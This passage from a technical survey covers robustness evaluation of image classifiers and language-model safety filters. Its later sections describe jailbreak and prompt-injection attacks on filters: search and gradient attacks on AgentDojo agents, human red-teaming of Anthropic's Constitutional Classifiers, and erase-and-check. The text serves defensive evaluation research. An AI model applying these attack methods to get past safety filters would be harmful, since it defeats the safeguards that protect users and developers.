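Real photographs may not behave like this, and newer measurements on them are more encouraging. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) fine-tuned 40 pretrained networks on six small image collections with two kinds of $\ell_\infty$ adversarial training. The networks were tested on unmodified images, under AutoAttack with $\ell_\infty$, $\ell_2$ and $\ell_1$ limits, and with 11 common distortions such as blur, snow and JPEG compression. Across the 80 combinations of network and training method, each given the longest full fine-tuning, the rank correlation between test conditions averaged 0.795 in absolute value. On two of the six collections, the best combination had more than 80% accuracy in every condition.

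A high rank correlation means the same networks tend to rank high in each test, but they may still lose a lot of accuracy from one test to the next. If three networks have 70%, 60% and 50% accuracy under one attack and 12%, 11% and 10% under another, the rank correlation is 1. The tests also included no rotations or patches.

Purifiers give weaker evidence. In *AMRM-Pure* (2026), the diffusion purifier ADBM, which its designers had tuned against $\ell_\infty$ attacks, had 49.6% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under $\ell_1$ attacks and 63.3% under $\ell_2$ attacks. DiffPure, which was not tuned this way, had 44.3% and 60.8%. The tuning may have helped against $\ell_1$ and $\ell_2$ attacks too, but these figures are only upper bounds on worst-case accuracy, and DiffPure's early $\ell_\infty$ figure turned out to be far too high.

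### Several allowed sets at once

If an attacker may choose from several allowed sets, the classifier has to withstand all of them on the same image. Let $r_1, \dots, r_k$ be its robust accuracies for the separate sets and $r_\cup$ its robust accuracy for their union. Then

$$1 - \sum_i (1 - r_i) \;\le\; r_\cup \;\le\; \min_i r_i.$$

As with several attacks within one allowed set, accuracy is below the upper bound whenever some images are vulnerable to another set but not to the most damaging one. It equals the lower bound when no image is vulnerable to more than one set.

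Tramèr and Boneh trained an MNIST network on both $\ell_\infty$ attacks and rotations with shifts. Of 1,000 test digits, it classified 896 correctly under the $\ell_\infty$ attack, 856 under rotations and shifts, and 838 under both. It therefore misclassified 86 digits under both attacks, 18 only under the $\ell_\infty$ attack and 58 only under rotations and shifts. Given only the separate figures of 896 and 856, the number classified correctly under both could have been anywhere from 752 to 856.

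Attack results are safe to use only in the right-hand inequality. Each measured accuracy may be too high, so using it in the left-hand side can give a false lower bound. Certified accuracies can be used there because they are lower bounds themselves.

Training one network on several attacks at once sacrifices some robustness. The best CIFAR-10 network against the union of $\ell_\infty$ and $\ell_1$ attacks had 61.1% accuracy. Separate networks, each trained and tested on one attack, had 71.0% and 66.2%, so a single network as good as both could have reached 66.2%. Combining two specialised networks in an ensemble does not solve the problem, because the ensemble may resist neither attack.

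A union still leaves out attackers who combine changes. Tramèr and Boneh let the attacker split his budget, for instance by using half the permitted rotation and half the permitted $\ell_\infty$ change:

| Dataset and changes | One kind per image | Split budget |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, $\ell_\infty$ and rotation | 83.8% | 62.6% |
| CIFAR-10, $\ell_\infty$ and rotation | 65.7% | 56.0% |
| CIFAR-10, $\ell_\infty$ and $\ell_1$ | 61.1% | 58.0% |

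Splitting the budget between $\ell_\infty$ and $\ell_1$ changes doesn't help the attacker against a linear classifier. If the full $\ell_\infty$ and $\ell_1$ budgets lower the margin by $a$ and $b$ respectively, a split lowers it by at most $\beta a + (1-\beta) b$, which is never more than the larger of $a$ and $b$. The small drop in the last row suggests that the CIFAR-10 network is nearly linear close to the images. But the damage from a rotation need not be proportional to its size. If half the rotation does 80% of the damage, the attacker can still use half the $\ell_\infty$ budget to do more.

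### Valid certificates for wrong labels

An attacker can also leave the allowed set and still get a certificate. Ghiasi, Shafahi and Goldstein (2020), in *Breaking certified defenses*, did this with an attack they call Shadow Attack. It makes changes that are large in $\ell_2$ distance but smooth, like a shadow falling across the picture. For a wrong label $\bar y$, the attack looks for a change $\delta$ that maximizes

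$$-\bar L(x+\delta, \bar y) - \lambda_c C(\delta) - \lambda_{tv} TV(\delta) - \lambda_s D(\delta).$$

The three penalties limit the overall change in each colour, the differences between neighbouring pixels, and the differences between the changes to red, green and blue. For a classifier with randomised smoothing, $\bar L$ is the average cross-entropy over 400 noisy copies of the image. Making it small causes the classifier to give nearly all the copies the wrong label, which also produces a large certified radius. The attack tries several wrong labels and keeps the best result.

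The attack found an adversarial example for every image on which the smoothed classifier did not abstain. A version that changes all three colour channels by the same amount succeeded 98.5% of the time. The table gives the average certified radii.

| Dataset | $\sigma$ | Unmodified images | Shadow Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.22 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.65 |
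| CIFAR-10 | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.85 |
| ImageNet | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| ImageNet | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.38 |
| ImageNet | 1.00 | 1.04 | 0.64 |

Ghiasi and colleagues write that the attacked images get larger radii on average, but the radii are smaller in the last two rows of the table. For ImageNet, the attack tried only ten wrong labels, which may have put it at a disadvantage.

They also attacked networks trained with interval bounds. At an $\ell_\infty$ limit of 8/255, nine small CIFAR-10 networks gave an average of 33% of the attacked images a wrong label with a certificate. The same networks gave only 28% of the unmodified images a correct label with a certificate.

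None of this contradicts the theorem behind the certificates. A certificate of radius $R'$ for the attacked image $x'$ proves that every image within $R'$ of $x'$ gets the same label as $x'$. It does not prove that this label is correct. Suppose the original image $x$ has the correct label and a certified radius $R$. The two balls cannot overlap, because an image in both would have two labels, and therefore

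$$\|x - x'\|_2 \ge R + R'.$$

At $\sigma = 0.5$, the average certified radii on CIFAR-10 are 0.47 and 0.65, so images with these radii must be at least 1.12 apart. This puts the attacker outside the original image's certified radius, where the certificate does not apply.

Certified accuracy on a test set is not affected either, because evaluators start from unmodified images and know the correct labels. A user who receives only $x'$ doesn't know the correct label and may take a large radius as a sign that the image is unmodified. On CIFAR-10, the attacked images had larger radii than the unmodified ones, so requiring a larger radius would not have excluded them.

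### Sets based on what an attacker can do

Another approach starts with the set $T(x)$ of inputs that a real attacker could substitute for $x$. A certificate for the allowed set $S(x)$ protects against this attacker if $S(x)$ contains all of $T(x)$. An adversarial example must belong to $T(x)$ to prove that the attacker can succeed. If $S(x)$ was chosen for mathematical convenience, it may leave out inputs the attacker can use and include inputs he can't.

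In malware detection, for example, the attacker wants a harmful program to pass as harmless, and the altered program must still run and do its harm. A small ball around the original file would exclude appending a megabyte of data that the program never reads, even though this leaves the program's behaviour intact. The ball would include changing one byte of an instruction, which may stop the program from working.

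For traffic signs, $T(x)$ depends on stickers, lighting, weather and camera position. *TestifAI* (2026) tests neural networks, including a classifier of German traffic signs. To get reference values, it applied every setting of its chosen distortions to every test image, so these values are exact for those settings. Accuracy dropped further and varied more under higher-order distortions, which apparently combine more effects. But average accuracy at one setting can hide a sign that the network misreads at that setting, and the tests don't cover other distortions, such as a sticker designed to fool the network.

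Zhang and colleagues define the allowed set by what an observer must see. If an attacker wants a chatbot to spread a false claim about a photograph, the photograph has to look ordinary to the person reading the answer. If he wants to get prohibited content past a filter, people must still recognise it as prohibited. The two attacks may use the same algorithm, but their constraints are opposite. Zhang and colleagues also point out that attackers often don't need invisible changes, because stickers or unusual inputs can achieve the same result.

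### When the true class changes

An allowed set can also be too large. If an attack turns a photograph of a horse into what everyone would call a cat, a classifier that answers "cat" is correct, but the benchmark counts an error. Attacked accuracy is then no longer an upper bound on robustness to changes that preserve the correct label.

In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) compared how accurately people label CIFAR-10 images with and without attacks at the standard limit of 8/255. Their best network had 93.68% accuracy on unmodified images and 73.71% under AutoAttack. It failed on 2,629 of the 10,000 test images, including 632 that it got wrong without any attack. Three members of the research team and GPT-4 labelled the attacked versions of these images, and the three people then labelled the unmodified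 versions. The three people's average accuracy was 25% lower on the attacked versions.

An image counted as valid if at least two of the four raters gave the original label, or if one rater did so with high confidence. By this rule, 727 images were invalid. In 39% of them, the network and most of the raters gave the same wrong label. The others showed no recognisable object of the original class.

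If people would have labelled the other 7,371 images correctly, their average accuracy on the whole attacked test set would be 90.46%. Leaving out the invalid images raises the network's accuracy to 79.49% and the estimate for people to 96.46%. But leaving out an image can overstate the network's robustness, because a different, valid change to the same image might also have caused an error. The network still failed on 1,902 valid images, so its robust accuracy against valid changes is at most 80.98% on the full test set.

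Bartoldson and colleagues conclude that perfect robustness on this benchmark is impossible. Their extrapolation from many training runs also levels off near 90%, and they estimate that reaching human performance would take about $10^{30}$ calculations, or 3,000 years on 25,000 graphics cards. The agreement between this plateau and the human figure is suggestive, but the human figure comes from only three people, all on the research team, and from images made to fool one network.

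Scores above 90% are also mathematically possible. If every pair of test images with different labels differs by more than 16/255 in at least one value, as almost any two photographs do, no two examples conflict and the optimal loss is 0. But a classifier with zero loss would have to call some pictures "horse" when everyone sees a cat. A classifier that agrees with people would probably score around 90%, so a higher score may mean worse answers.

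One can also remove the problematic changes from the allowed set. *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* (2025) keeps only those $\ell_\infty$ changes that also satisfy a second limit, meant to exclude "unsafe" ones. On ImageNet, robust accuracy rose for all the RobustBench networks tested, and their ranking changed somewhat. A rise is expected with a smaller set, but some of it may come from a weaker search, because the test ran ordinary AutoAttack and then moved the changes it found into the smaller set. The paper notes that attacks designed for the new set often give lower robust accuracy.

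The problem also affects tests with common image distortions. In *DecisionRobust* (2026), checking the labels lowered the failure rate in these tests on every dataset, in one case from 33.1% to 20.9%.

### Learning when the allowed set is unknown

Even if nobody can write down $T(x)$, someone may have a program that carries out attacks. In *Adversarially Robust Learning with Unknown Perturbation Sets*, Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2021) studied what a learner can guarantee in that case for problems with two labels. Their results use an online learner, which receives one example at a time and updates its classifier after each mistake. The Littlestone dimension $D$ of a family of classifiers is the most mistakes the best online learner can be forced to make when some member of the family labels every example correctly. If the family has 1,024 possible cut-off points on a line, $D$ is 10,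 because the learner can halve the remaining options after each mistake. If the cut-off can be any real number, $D$ is infinite.

First suppose the attack program is perfect, so it finds an adversarial example whenever one exists. The learner attacks its current classifier on each training example, updates the classifier on the altered input whenever an attack succeeds, and stops after a full pass with no successes. If some classifier in the family is fully robust, the learner makes at most $D$ updates before stopping. With roughly $D/\epsilon$ training examples, the final classifier has a worst-case loss of at most $\epsilon$ on new data. The learner can cover several allowed sets by running a perfect attack for each, but perfect attacks are generally infeasible to compute.

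With an imperfect attack program, the learner tests its current classifier on fresh examples, updates it after each successful attack, and stops when one classifier has survived $k$ attacks in a row. A classifier that the attack fools with a probability above $\epsilon$ survives that long with a probability of at most $(1-\epsilon)^k \le e^{-\epsilon k}$. The learner goes through at most $D+1$ classifiers, so the chance that it stops at a bad one is at most $(D+1)e^{-\epsilon k}$. To keep this below $\delta$, it needs

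$$k \ge \frac{1}{\epsilon}\ln\frac{D+1}{\delta}.$$

For $D = 100$, $\epsilon = 0.01$ and $\delta = 0.05$, $k$ is about 760, and the whole procedure takes at most about 77,000 attacks.

The limit on the number of attacks is much higher for neural networks. A network with a million 32-bit weights has at most $2^{32{,}000{,}000}$ settings, so $D$ is at most 32 million, and the same formula gives an upper limit of about 65 billion attacks, though fewer may be enough. The best online learner would also have to keep track of all the settings that are still possible, which no computer can do. Montasser and colleagues admit that their methods may not be easy to implement yet. They also prove that some dependence on $D$ is unavoidable, even for a learner that knows the distribution of the unmodified data.

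The guarantee for imperfect attacks assumes that some classifier in the family defeats the attack program completely, which nobody has shown for real image classifiers. The guarantee also applies only to the attack program used in training. That program may respond to the final classifier, but it must follow the same rule it followed in training. A stronger program could succeed far more often.

A learner that keeps updating after release gets a broader guarantee. If some classifier in the family is fully robust, the best online learner suffers at most $D$ successful attacks, even if the attacker changes methods along the way. But after each successful attack, the learner must find out that it happened, see the altered input and learn the correct label.

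## Do attack-based figures hold for language-model filters?

A language-model filter is a classifier that reads the text going into or coming out of a language model and blocks text it classifies as harmful. As with image classifiers, attack-based figures for these filters give only an upper bound on worst-case robustness. A failed search is even harder to interpret for filters, because the set of possible attacks is hard to describe and people still find attacks that automated methods miss.

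The filters are meant to stop two kinds of attack. In a jailbreak, the user tries to get an answer that the model's developer has forbidden. In a prompt injection, an outsider plants instructions in an email or other material that the model will read while working for someone else.

### The missing allowed set

An attacker who alters a photograph usually has to stay close to the original, but a jailbreaker can use any text that gets past the filter and still gets a useful answer from the model. The allowed set therefore contains nearly every possible text. Language models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about $10^{94}$ possible 20-token texts.

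There is no agreed measure of distance between texts that would limit which inputs to consider. Adding the word "not" can reverse the meaning of a sentence, and a translation can change every word and keep the meaning. An evaluator may restrict the attacker to a list of synonyms, but real attackers have no reason to keep to it.

Gradients also help less with text than with images, because an attacker can make a pixel slightly brighter but can only swap one token for another, and the effect of a swap is hard to predict. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (October 2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues give the example of Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), a well-known attack that uses 256,000 queries (500 steps of 512) to optimize 20 tokens. They add that expert humans routinely do better than the automated attacks.

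Success is also harder to check, because a grader, often another language model, has to judge whether the answer is harmful and detailed enough. An attack can therefore appear to succeed by fooling the grader. Nasr and colleagues saw their own automated attacker do this, so they checked the apparent successes by hand.

### Twelve defences and a fixed test set

Nasr and colleagues attacked twelve published defences, most of which had originally been reported to have attack success rates near zero. Three of the defences add instructions to the prompt, three train the model on known attacks, four are filters, and two rely on a test that the attacker is not supposed to know about.

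The researchers used four kinds of attack. Gradient methods work much as they do for images. In reinforcement learning, a language model proposes attacks and learns from their scores. Search methods keep a pool of attempts and have a language model vary the promising ones. Human attacks came from an online competition with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. For each defence, the researchers ran only the attacks they expected to work.

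They tested the filters on AgentDojo, a benchmark where an AI agent uses tools to handle tasks such as email and travel, and an attacker plants text to make it do something else. The table shows how often the attacker succeeded when the filters protected two 2025 models, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini. The fixed attack is a template included in the benchmark. The last column gives the benchmark's utility score, which measures how well the agent does its assigned tasks.

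| Filter | Gemini, fixed attack | Gemini, search | GPT-5 Mini, fixed attack | GPT-5 Mini, search | Gemini, utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% | 74% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 0% | 81% | 39% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 0% | 75% | 72% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 0% | 56% | 59% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% | 39% |

The paper's text gives the Gemini results as above 90% for the first three filters and 71% for PIGuard, but its table gives 90% for two of those three. The test used only 80 scenarios, so small differences mean little.

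The GPT-5 Mini columns show that fixed test sets can overstate how well a filter protects a model. The template never worked on this model, with or without a filter, so a developer who relied on it could have concluded that any of the four filters gave perfect protection. The search succeeded in 75% of scenarios without a filter and in at least 49% with one. Fixed sets are especially misleading when developers also use them to design or train a defence. MetaSecAlign, a model trained to ignore injections, had a reported attack success rate of 2% on AgentDojo's fixed attacks, but the search raised it to 96%.

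PIGuard resisted the search best, but it also cut Gemini's utility score almost in half. A filter that blocked everything would have an attack success rate of zero. Nasr and colleagues doubt that the filters would keep their modest robustness if they were tuned to an acceptable false-alarm rate.

They also warn that their figures cannot be compared across defences, because the benchmarks and attacks differed, and that they did not try to measure how hard each defence is to break. They assumed an attacker with a lot of computing power. The search also received the filter's confidence score and decision after each attempt, which a real attacker might never see.

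These advantages probably don't account for most of the successes. With Gemini, in scenarios where the search succeeded, the median number of queries before the first success was between 21 and 30 for the first three filters and 46 for PIGuard. Hiding the defence did not help much. MELON, one of the defences with a secret test, runs the agent twice and compares its actions. When it protected Llama 3.3, the search succeeded 76% of the time if the attacker didn't know how the defence worked and 95% of the time if the attacker had full knowledge of it.

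### Five hundred people against one search

In 29 scenarios, the search and the people in the competition attacked the same defended system. The search succeeded in 69% of these scenarios, using up to 800 queries per scenario, while at least one person succeeded in every scenario.

The collective figure doesn't show that a typical participant was better than the search, because it counts a scenario as broken if anyone broke it, much like combining several attacks image by image. If 200 people each had an independent 2% chance of success, at least one would succeed 98% of the time. Only three people tried all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded in 75%, and the other two did worse than the search. The search ran only once per scenario, and Nasr and colleagues expect that several runs would have improved its results considerably.

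The collective figure is still the right one for a worst-case bound. It gives a robustness of zero on these 29 scenarios, whereas the search alone would have made 31% of them appear safe.

Average success per submission is a much worse guide. When PromptGuard protected Gemini 2.5 Flash, 23.8% of submissions succeeded, compared with 9.3% without the filter. The two challenges probably attracted different people, or participants practiced different amounts, since the filter is unlikely to have helped attackers that much.

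### Hours of red-teaming at Anthropic

Red-teaming means attacking a system to test it, usually with the developer's permission. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has published unusually detailed red-teaming results for its own filters. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a pair of filters aimed at chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. One filter checks the prompt, and the other checks the answer as the model writes it and can stop it partway. Both learn from examples that a language model generates from a written list of permitted and forbidden content.

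The red-teamers were looking for a universal jailbreak, an approach that reliably gets detailed answers to the vast majority of forbidden questions in a field. About 183 active participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417) on ten questions. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 per report. No attack in the 113 reports got answers to all ten questions with at least half the detail that an unprotected model gives.

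However, this prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, so nobody could have deployed it. A bug outside the classifiers caused the apparent universal jailbreak in one report by letting through up to 128 more tokens after the output filter had raised an alarm.

Sharma and colleagues then built a version that increased refusals on ordinary traffic by only 0.38 percentage points. It blocked over 95% of a set of synthetic jailbreaks, compared with 14% for the model alone. The set included kinds of attack absent from the training data, but it was still a fixed test set.

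With similar total effort, people did better against a public demonstration in February 2025 than they had against the prototype. The demonstration apparently used the less restrictive design. According to Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours on eight questions. Nobody got through all eight in the first five days, but four participants had by the end of the seventh, one of them with a universal jailbreak.

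Anthropic points out that the demonstration was easier than a real attack in two ways. Participants could have an automatic grader check their answers, whereas a real attacker would have to try out the instructions. Anthropic also left the filters unchanged throughout, although in practice it could investigate suspicious users and fix weaknesses.

The programmer and blogger Simon Willison objected to the focus on universal jailbreaks, because a jailbreak that works on only some of the questions would also reveal a worrying gap. In nine reports on the prototype, attackers got substantive answers to more than six of the ten questions. Sharma and colleagues reply in effect that a non-expert needs help with many steps. If a task has ten independent steps and an attacker gets a detailed answer to each with probability 0.6, the chance of getting all ten answers is only 0.6%. But an attacker can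 also retry a failed step or switch to another jailbreak, so the chance could be higher.

### From thirteen vulnerabilities to one

The successor filters read each answer together with the prompt that led to it. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) compare three versions of these filters with the earlier design. They count an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it draws answers at least half as detailed as an unprotected model's on more than five of eight questions.

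| System | Red-teaming queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per 1,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier design, separate filters | 695,000 | 13 | 0.0187 |
| One filter for prompt and answer | 226,000 | 2 | 0.0089 |
| Cheap filter first, stronger one if needed | 569,000 | 5 | 0.0088 |
| Production version | 198,000 | 1 | 0.0051 |

The production version first screens the model's internal activations, which takes very little computation, and passes suspicious cases to a stronger filter. In a month-long trial, it flagged only 0.05% of real traffic. Red-teamers spent about 1,736 hours on it without finding a universal jailbreak. Anthropic's post *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* says that nobody has found one yet, but acknowledges that no AI system on the market has perfectly robust defences.

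The falling rates are encouraging, but the counts are small. At the earlier design's rate, we would expect 3.7 vulnerabilities in 198,000 queries. If vulnerabilities turned up independently, a design no better than the earlier one would still have a 12% chance of showing one or none. The questions and bounties also changed between tests, which could have affected the rates.

The third system is a better reason for caution. Nobody in the bounty programme found a universal jailbreak for it in 569,000 queries, but experts outside the programme found one with substantial effort and automated tools. The production version's published test included about a third as many queries.

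A jailbroken model may also give the attacker less useful answers than an unprotected model would. Cunningham and colleagues tested two attacks that disguise the request and the answer, and measured Claude Opus 4's accuracy on difficult science questions in that form. Accuracy fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with one attack and to 49% with the other. The difference suggests that attackers could find disguises that reduce accuracy less.

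### Bounds tied to a budget

If a worst-case bound is unattainable, one could instead bound the damage an attacker can do with a limited budget. Red-teaming still gives only a lower bound on that damage, because red-teamers try only some of the attacks the budget allows. To get an upper bound, one has to assume that real attackers search no better than the red-teamers did.

Suppose they don't, and that universal jailbreaks turn up at a constant average rate per hour of work. Finding none in 1,736 hours then rules out, with 95% confidence, any rate above about 3 per 1,736 hours, so an attacker would need at least 580 hours on average. The same calculation gives about 1,600 hours for the prototype. But the experts who broke the third system show how easily the first assumption can fail, and a constant rate is also doubtful because attackers learn.

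Reported discovery times also need careful interpretation. In the earlier design, people found four jailbreaks that got the model to answer every question, after a self-reported average of 27 hours. This average leaves out everyone who found nothing, so it understates the total effort per jailbreak.

A budget-limited figure can still help a developer decide whether to release a system. An attack that takes hundreds of hours and thousands of blocked messages deters casual users and gives the developer time to notice, while one that takes 46 queries does neither. Nasr and colleagues note that cryptography also relies on attackers having limited resources, but breaking a good cipher would take more computation than anyone has. They don't regard a defence as secure in the cryptographic sense if a cluster of graphics cards can defeat it in a day.

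The main weakness of a budget-limited claim is that attackers can share their work. If one person spends 600 hours on a universal jailbreak and publishes it, the next person can copy it in a minute, until the developer blocks it. The relevant budget is therefore that of the most determined person likely to publish, not the average user. Attackers can also do more with the same budget as tools improve, including AI agents that write attacks. A budget-limited claim should state the attackers' hours, queries and feedback, and how success was defined. The developer should repeat the test when better attack tools appear.

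### Erase-and-check

Existing certificates for text cover only narrow kinds of change. In *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting*, Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023) consider an attacker who appends a sequence $\alpha$ of up to $d$ tokens to a harmful prompt $P$ to get it past a filter. Their method, erase-and-check, runs the filter on the whole prompt and on each version with its last $1, 2, \ldots, d$ tokens removed. If the filter flags any of these versions as harmful, the method blocks the prompt.

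The proof takes one line. If the attacker added five tokens, the version with five tokens erased is exactly $P$, so the method blocks the attacked prompt whenever the filter recognises $P$. Writing 1 for "harmful" and 0 for "safe", and averaging over harmful prompts, this gives

$$\mathbb{E}_P\big[\text{erase-and-check}(P+\alpha)\big] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_P\big[\text{filter}(P)\big] \qquad \text{for } |\alpha| \le d.$$

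Certified accuracy is therefore at least the filter's ordinary accuracy on harmful prompts, which can be measured without attacks. That accuracy was 92% for the language model Llama 2 and 100% for DistilBERT, a small classifier that Kumar and colleagues trained for the purpose. Both models are old, but the proof works for any filter. Without the certified procedure, 20 added tokens were enough to get every harmful test prompt past the DistilBERT filter.

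The cost depends on where the attacker may add tokens. For a prompt that is 30 tokens long when it arrives, the method needs at most this many checks:

| Added tokens may go | Up to 6 tokens | Up to 20 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| At the end | 7 | 21 |
| Anywhere, in one block | 166 | 411 |
| Anywhere, scattered | 768,212 | about 1.05 billion |

With DistilBERT on an A100 graphics card, covering a single block of up to 30 tokens took 0.3 seconds per prompt, while covering six scattered tokens took 28 seconds. Checking a random 30% of the shortened versions still caught more than 90% of prompts from a GCG attack on the end of the prompt, but this faster check provides no certificate.

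Each extra check also adds a chance of a false alarm. If the filter wrongly flagged one harmless text in 1,000, independently each time, 411 checks would block 34% of harmless prompts. Kumar and colleagues reduced this problem by also training DistilBERT on shortened harmless prompts, and the method then classified about 98% of harmless prompts correctly in the single-block test. The certificate does not protect harmless prompts from being flagged, so a filter that flagged everything would have a certified accuracy of 100%.

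The certificate also does not cover changes to $P$ itself. A paraphrase or translation of the request is a new prompt, and the guarantee applies to it only if the filter flags the new wording. The 100% figure comes from 120 test prompts in the same collection as the training prompts, whereas an attacker can choose any wording. This gap is serious because Sharma and colleagues found that harmless-sounding paraphrases were one of the two main strategies in the most successful reports on their prototype.

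Unlike erase-and-check, word-substitution certificates cover replacements from a fixed list of synonyms but not added text. The two could in principle work together. If a certificate proved that the filter flags every permitted rewording of $P$, erase-and-check would extend the proof to each of those rewordings with up to $d$ tokens added. A paraphrase that uses words outside the list or changes the sentence structure would still have no guarantee.
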